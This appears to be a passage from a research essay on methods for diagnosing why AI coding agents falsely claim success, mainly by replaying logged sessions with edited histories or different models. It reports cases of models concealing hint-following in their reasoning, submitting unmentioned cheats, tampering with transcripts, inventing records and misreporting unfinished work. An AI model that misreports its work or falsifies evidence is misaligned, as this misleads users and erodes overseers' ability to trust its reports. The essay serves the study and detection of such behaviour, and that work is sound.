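Companies rarely publish the intermediate versions of their models, but the developers of OLMo 3 do. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares four stages of OLMo 3's training on 100 multiple-choice questions, with 20 attempts at each. The prompt contained a hint pointing to one answer. When a model followed the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning disclosed this or presented the answer as the model's own.

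The model concealed that it had followed the hint much less often after it learned from example answers. It concealed this more often again after preference tuning, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, made the model less likely to follow the hint but barely changed how often it concealed doing so.

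For this model, outcome-graded reinforcement learning did not introduce the concealment. That fits the earlier point that tests of the final result don't check the closing message, while preference tuning compares whole responses, including how convincing they sound. The trained-tendency account could be right that training causes false reports but wrong that outcome-graded reinforcement learning is the main cause. The evidence is indirect, though, because leaving a hint out of the reasoning on an exam question is quite different from telling a user that a database has been repaired.

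In experiments on loopholes, Golechha and colleagues found that some models worked through a problem honestly in their reasoning and then submitted a cheat they had never mentioned. In one pair of runs with similar rates of cheating, this happened more often when training penalised the model more heavily for drifting from its original behaviour. With only two runs, the cause remains uncertain. Still, if training can change what a model writes in its reasoning as well as what it does, a drop in openly dishonest reasoning doesn't necessarily mean a drop in dishonest reports.

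### A new model in an old conversation

Another problem with comparing two models on full sessions is that each makes its own mistakes along the way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a partial solution. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each. An automatic system then labelled the replies for several kinds of deception.

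Both models reply to the same history, including any errors in it, so a more confusing session can't explain a difference between their replies, but a difference in ability still can. The new model also continues a conversation that another model wrote, and OpenAI warns that the original tools and settings are hard to reconstruct.

One of the behaviours OpenAI looked for was using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, which it had found in GPT-5.1 and classified as deceptive. OpenAI's description of the check does not identify which part of GPT-5.1's training, such as a particular reward, caused the behaviour. Applying the method to two versions of a model that differ in a single reward would come much closer to linking deception to that reward, especially as part of a full replay of a coding session.

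### Grading the report separately

If agents misreport their work because graders can't verify the reports, developers could score the report and the work separately. Yang and colleagues recommend doing this and checking each claim against the session record. An agent that failed but said so would get a low score for the task and a high one for the report. OpenAI's experiment with separate confessions follows a similar principle, but its 4.4% rate of unconfessed violations was measured after training, so it doesn't show how much training changed the rate. A model might also confess accurately and still mislead the user in its ordinary closing message.

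The scoring has to reward useful information as well as penalise false claims. Otherwise an agent can get a perfect score by saying almost nothing, or by adding so many warnings that the user learns nothing. Yang and colleagues propose that evaluators compare three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one that hedges too much. A good grader should prefer the accurate one.

Graders that read reports also give models something new to exploit. Yang and colleagues cite a project called Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to simulate computer systems' responses learned to insert assurances of success. These raised its scores from an AI judge without making the simulation more accurate. The reward directly encouraged unsupported claims, although the model was not a coding agent reporting on its own work.

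Checking each claim against the transcript would make this harder, as long as the agent can't change the transcript. When OpenAI's agents recently broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, some expected a grader to inspect their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Ghosh avoided the problem by having a program outside the agent's reach sign a record of every command. Developers who want to reward honest reports would need a similar record during training, or they may teach agents to falsify the evidence as well as the report.

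## How replaying a session could separate the explanations

A session record that the agent can't alter would also allow a more direct experiment. Researchers could restart a failed session just before the agent's closing message, change either the history or the model, and see how often the false report comes back. To interpret the results, they would have to account for incidents where both explanations are true.

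### Both causes in one incident

Suppose the agent that moved only 8,000 of 20,000 customer addresses counts the rows before it finishes, finds 8,000, and still tells the user that every address has moved. The copying tool failed without reporting an error, which left the job unfinished, and a tendency to claim success then led the agent to report that the job was done. If either cause had been absent, the report would have been true.

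A formula can keep the two causes apart. Let F be the chance that the agent fails at the job, and u the share of its failures that it doesn't notice. Let a be the chance that it claims success after a failure it missed, and b the chance that it claims success after a failure it noticed. Then

chance of a false report = F × [u × a + (1 − u) × b]

Accumulating errors raise F and u, while a trained tendency to claim success raises b. With F = 0.4, u = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the chance of a false success claim is 0.4 × (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.20. If harder jobs double F to 0.8, the chance rises to 0.40, although the agent responds to failure as before. If new training instead raises b to 0.5, the chance rises to 0.28, although the agent fails no more often. We can't tell from the overall rate which of these happened, because raising F to 0.56 would also give 0.28.

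If F doubles and b rises to 0.5, the chance goes from 20% to 56%, an increase of 36 percentage points. Separately, the two changes would add only 20 and 8 points. The other 8 points appear only when both changes occur, so researchers need a rule for dividing them. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) addresses the same problem, for cases where two steps of a session jointly cause a bad outcome, by using the Shapley value. This averages the effect of adding each cause over every order in which the causes could be added. Here it assigns 24 points to the extra failures and 12 to the higher b.

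The formula leaves out false reports about successful work, such as a claim to have run tests that were never run but would have passed. Some of its variables could also fit either explanation. For example, training could teach a model to skip its final checks, which would raise u without making the model more likely to contradict what it has seen.

### Restarting before the closing message

A replay starts from a session that has already failed, so F is 1. The rate of false reports then depends only on whether the model notices the failure and what it says in each case. Researchers cut the log just before the closing message, have the model write that message many times, and compare each version with the actual state of the system. They do this with four histories:

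- the history as logged
- the same history with its errors corrected, so that accurate outputs replace misleading ones and the agent's mistaken statements are gone, but the job is still unfinished
- neutral text as long as the original session, followed by a short, true summary of what the agent did and where the job stands
- the short summary alone, in a fresh session

Stopping at one decision avoids rerunning the whole task, which is resource-intensive, as *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes. That paper edits an agent's context in this way to find faults in how the surrounding program manages the context. Stopping early also avoids later steps, which may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

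Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) warn in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a corrected history does not match a system that the error has already damaged. If researchers change the log to show that all 20,000 addresses moved when the table holds 8,000, they give the agent a new false belief. If they also complete the table, a claim of success becomes true, so there is no false report to measure. They therefore have to correct the agent's information and leave the failure in place, for example by changing the tool's output to "8,000 of 20,000 rows copied".

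They should also correct all the errors together before testing them one by one, because several errors may support the same false belief. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues found a similar interaction in *Why Did My Model Do That?* when they asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a surveillance company working in Myanmar. The model often added warnings for the investors. Changing the country to Sweden made no difference on its own, but it clearly reduced the warnings once the researchers removed several other reasons for concern.

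The third and fourth histories contain the same facts, so any difference in results must come from the added text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, which studied conversations where a user reveals a task bit by bit. They replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write its final answer again. In 264 conversations, this raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply, the gain was 0.068. The gain therefore came from removing the content of the earlier replies rather than from shortening them. However, the scores measured the quality of the answers, not their honesty.

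Starting a fresh session removes the earlier text, but it may also stop the model from treating the failure as its own. Singh and colleagues gave models a simple maths test and a note in which the writer said they had made the questions too easy, to prevent an accurate assessment of the model for use in autonomous weapons. They then asked whether the model had seen anything suspicious. DeepSeek R1 falsely answered no in 46.9% of runs when an earlier instance of itself had supposedly written the note, but in only 7.4% when the writer was a human developer. The other models' rates fell by at most half. An agent might therefore report more honestly in a fresh session because it has no earlier conduct to be consistent with. Researchers could check this by running the fresh session twice, attributing the failed work to the agent itself in one version and to a different agent in the other.

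Three models would continue each history: the model used in the logged session, the same model before reinforcement learning, and a model from another developer. OpenAI's replays of past conversations changed only the model. Shah describes ways to change either the model or the history, but tested the method's accuracy only on small artificial examples with known causes.

If the model has to write its message immediately, researchers need only text for the replay. If it can run commands first, they also need a working copy of the system, but they learn whether the model would have checked its work. An agent that rarely checks, but reports honestly when it does, has a high u and a low b.

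### What each explanation predicts

The table gives illustrative rates of false claims of success. They assume that a model claims success 90% of the time when it has missed the failure. When it has noticed the failure, it claims success 10% of the time, or 50% if reinforcement learning has given it a tendency to do so. The logged history is assumed to make the failure clear under the trained tendency, hide it completely under accumulating errors, and lead the model to miss it half the time under the mixture. The other three histories always make the failure clear.

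| Explanation and model | As logged | Errors corrected | Neutral text, then summary | Summary in a fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tendency, before reinforcement learning | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Trained tendency, after reinforcement learning | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trained tendency, other developer | 10–50% | 10–50% | 10–50% | 10–50% |
| Accumulating errors, all three models | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
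| Mixture, before reinforcement learning | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mixture, after reinforcement learning | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mixture, other developer | 50–70% | 10–50% | 10–50% | 10–50% |

If accumulating errors cause the misreporting, correcting the session's history lowers the rate of false reports for every model, and the models barely differ. If a trained tendency causes it, the rate depends on the model and hardly changes when the history is corrected. The ranges for the other developer's model reflect that model's own training, which may or may not have produced the tendency.

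If both explanations are partly right, both comparisons show a difference. Reinforcement learning then adds 20 points with the logged history but 40 with the corrected one, because a model can contradict evidence of failure only if it has detected that evidence. A study that compared the models only on logged sessions would therefore underestimate the effect of training.

Some results would fit none of the rows. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the rate from 50% to 82% with the logged history, but both versions stayed at 10% after the correction. By the formula, u would have risen from 0.5 to 0.9 while b stayed the same. Training would have made the model worse at noticing failures rather than more willing to misreport one it had seen. If the rate were already high before reinforcement learning, even with a clear account of the failure, the tendency would have to come from an earlier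 stage of training. If the rate were high after the long neutral text but low after the summary alone, the problem would be length, which neither explanation predicts.

Researchers can't observe u directly, but they could copy the session just before the report and ask the copy whether the job is finished, which leaves the original's report unaffected. A wrong answer suggests that the model has missed the failure, while a right one shows only that it can find the failure when asked. The wording of the question may also affect the answer. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, Kimi K2 Thinking was supposed to work out a secret number but sometimes read it from a file. When asked afterwards about its own conduct, it called reading the file legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did so when asked about the same conduct in the third person. *Model Incrimination* (2026) relies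 on agreement between separate experiments because nobody has an independent record of why a model acted.

A false report may also be almost certain long before the agent writes it. Researchers could restart the session from earlier and earlier points until new continuations often end in an honest report. Shah uses the term "point of commitment" for the last step at which a new decision can still change the outcome. If that point comes where the agent accepts a misleading output, an error is the more likely cause. If the agent could still have reported either honestly or falsely after reading a clear error message, a trained tendency to claim success is more plausible.

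### Checking that the replay is faithful

Restarting a session can change its outcome even if nobody edits the history. Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this in *ReplayRCA*. In their benchmark, a model tries to rescue another agent's failed office task by replacing one action. They also restart the task from the same step with the original action, and subtract that success rate from the success rate with the replacement. Before each restart, they check that every earlier observation reappears byte for byte.

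A study of false reports needs the same control, with the logged history restarted unchanged. The benchmark excludes runs whose outcomes vary too much between restarts, and Canale and Soulis kept 103 of 143 candidate runs. A study of false reports should keep unstable sessions, because excluding them would hide how often a false report depends on chance.

Copies restored from a saved state can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated planning task in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies restored from the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, the copies matched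 the original run in all 24 states.

Commercial models add randomness that outsiders can't control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed. They could compare four pairs of replies, and none matched. So researchers will usually have to compare rates over many continuations instead of reproducing one reply exactly.

OpenAI's replays show how large the errors can be. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns. The rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay and the real product, which they could measure by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. An error that large exceeds any difference in the table of predictions,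 but it may partly cancel out when researchers compare two histories in the same replay environment.

Coding sessions are especially hard to replay because the agent may depend on websites and files that have since changed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using a second language model to imitate the tools. This model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool responses, which made the simulated sessions almost impossible to distinguish from real ones. One risk of using this method to study false reports is that the simulated output might show a failure more clearly than the original tool's output did.

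### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists information that could help explain or reconstruct an incident. The table applies that list to a replay.

| Record | Use in a replay |
|---|---|
| System prompt, user messages and any files or web pages the agent read | Rebuilds the text available to the model |
| Written reasoning, commands, outputs and messages, with times | Locates the errors and the point at which to restart |
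| Logs of the surrounding program | Show which outputs it shortened, condensed or never passed on |
| Exact model version, temperature and random seed | Allow the same model to continue with the same settings |
| Tool versions, error codes and the state of files and databases before and after each action | Restore the system and show whether the report was true |
| Change logs for the model's training and the surrounding program | Identify versions that make a useful comparison |

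The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is often hidden from users. It may include instructions to be brief, to sound confident or to finish without asking questions, any of which could affect how the agent reports its work. Investigators who replay a session without it might blame training for behavior the product's designers had asked for. Ezell and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive material out of public incident reports, while developers keep the full records for investigators.

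Those records may not last. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. Under agreements with some customers, the company normally stored nothing. A user who discovers invented records three months later might find the log gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period, extending it if an investigation needs more time, and keeping logs longer for agents doing riskier work.

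The original model version may become unavailable too. An investigator can replay an old log with a newer model, but this shows only what the newer model would have reported. Without the developer's help, outsiders can usually test how the session history affected the report, but not how training did. For serious cases, Ezell and colleagues propose secure access to the original model and its runtime environment.

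Public reporting falls well short of this. Ezell and colleagues found that incident databases contained no activity logs or details of the systems and tools involved, and that developers mostly did not publish their internal analyses. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, these reports would include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but the EU had not yet described how to carry out such an analysis. Most false reports by coding agents probably do too little damage to fall under these rules.

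By 2026, some developers were at least collecting suitable sessions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to monitor their internal coding agents, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models take harmful actions. The essay lists the message history and file system snapshots as the minimum needed to reproduce an incident.

Researchers have also been slow to adopt replay. Two language-model reviewers classified 41 papers on agent failures for Pakhomov and Nijkamp. One reviewer found a single paper that restored a session partway through and continued it with the same agent, and the other found three. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's failure to something in its history should test this by changing the history, and should report how closely an unedited replay matches the original.

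### Recognised tests and rare reports

A model that recognises a test may be more honest than usual. Replays are harder to recognise as tests because they begin with real work. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether sessions came from real use or from an evaluation, the model labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and nearly all of the standard tests. Editing a replay could make it easier to recognise, since pages of neutral text look strange in a coding session. Researchers should measure how often the model identifies each version as a test, and treat a difference between versions as a possible cause of any difference in honesty.

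The number of samples needed depends on how rare false reports are. By the usual approximation, researchers need about 17 continuations for each combination of history and model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-report rates of 10% and 50% at the 5% significance level. To distinguish 2% from 4%, they need about 1,140 for each combination, or nearly 14,000 for all twelve. If a false report occurs once in 1,000 continuations, they need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

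*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed by concentrating them on partly written texts that seem likely to lead to the rare outcome. The method uses the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small samples instead. When it used 900 samples to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful for planning a release but too imprecise for comparing two histories.

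Replaying sessions that ended in a false report makes the behaviour easier to find, but those sessions are not typical. Researchers should also replay failed sessions in which the agent was honest, to see whether a misleading history would have changed its report. They need many sessions of both kinds, because even a thousand continuations of one session are evidence about only that session. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that a single session may never show whether a model is seeking apparent success or lacks the ability to do better. It suggests studying how the behaviour changes with task difficulty and the level of oversight.

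### Replaying the Gemini CLI and Replit cases

The Gemini CLI session would be easier to replay, because Gupta shared what appears to be the full conversation and researchers could rebuild a small Windows folder with little effort. They would restart after the agent had moved the last file, just before it declared that stage complete. For the corrected history, they could add a listing of the destination that showed one file where the new folder should be.

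Changing the earlier output of "mkdir" to a clear error would test something different. An agent that saw the error would probably create the folder some other way, so there would be no failure to report. That edit lowers F in the formula, while the later listing lowers u.

If all three models declared the work complete when given the logged history but disclosed the problem after the listing, the result would favour accumulated errors. If the version after reinforcement learning still declared it complete but the earlier version did not, the result would favour a trained tendency. Only Google could run the second comparison on the original model.

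To replay the Replit session, researchers would need Replit's logs, because Lemkin published only part of it. They would also need to restart it several times, since the false reports may have had different causes. For the disputed unit test, they would first check what the test printed. If it printed a clear failure and the agent still reported success in many continuations, a trained tendency would be the better explanation, especially if the version of the model from before reinforcement learning reported the failure. If the test passed because it checked the wrong thing, and adding a note about this mistake made the agent's reports accurate, the mistake would explain the false reports.

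For the invented people, the restart should come on day four, before the first fake entry. It would be evidence for a trained tendency if the models often invented people and presented them as real even with a short, accurate history. It would be evidence for accumulating errors if they labelled the entries as sample data and described them as real only after the label had dropped out of the context window.

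Testing the false claim about rollback requires adding only one document, the relevant part of Replit's quick-start guide. If every model then stopped making the claim, missing information would explain it. If the claim persisted, neither explanation would fit well.

Newer models may have been trained on accounts of both incidents, and their responses might reflect those well-known accounts instead of the evidence in the session. Replays with those models should therefore use different names, files and wording.
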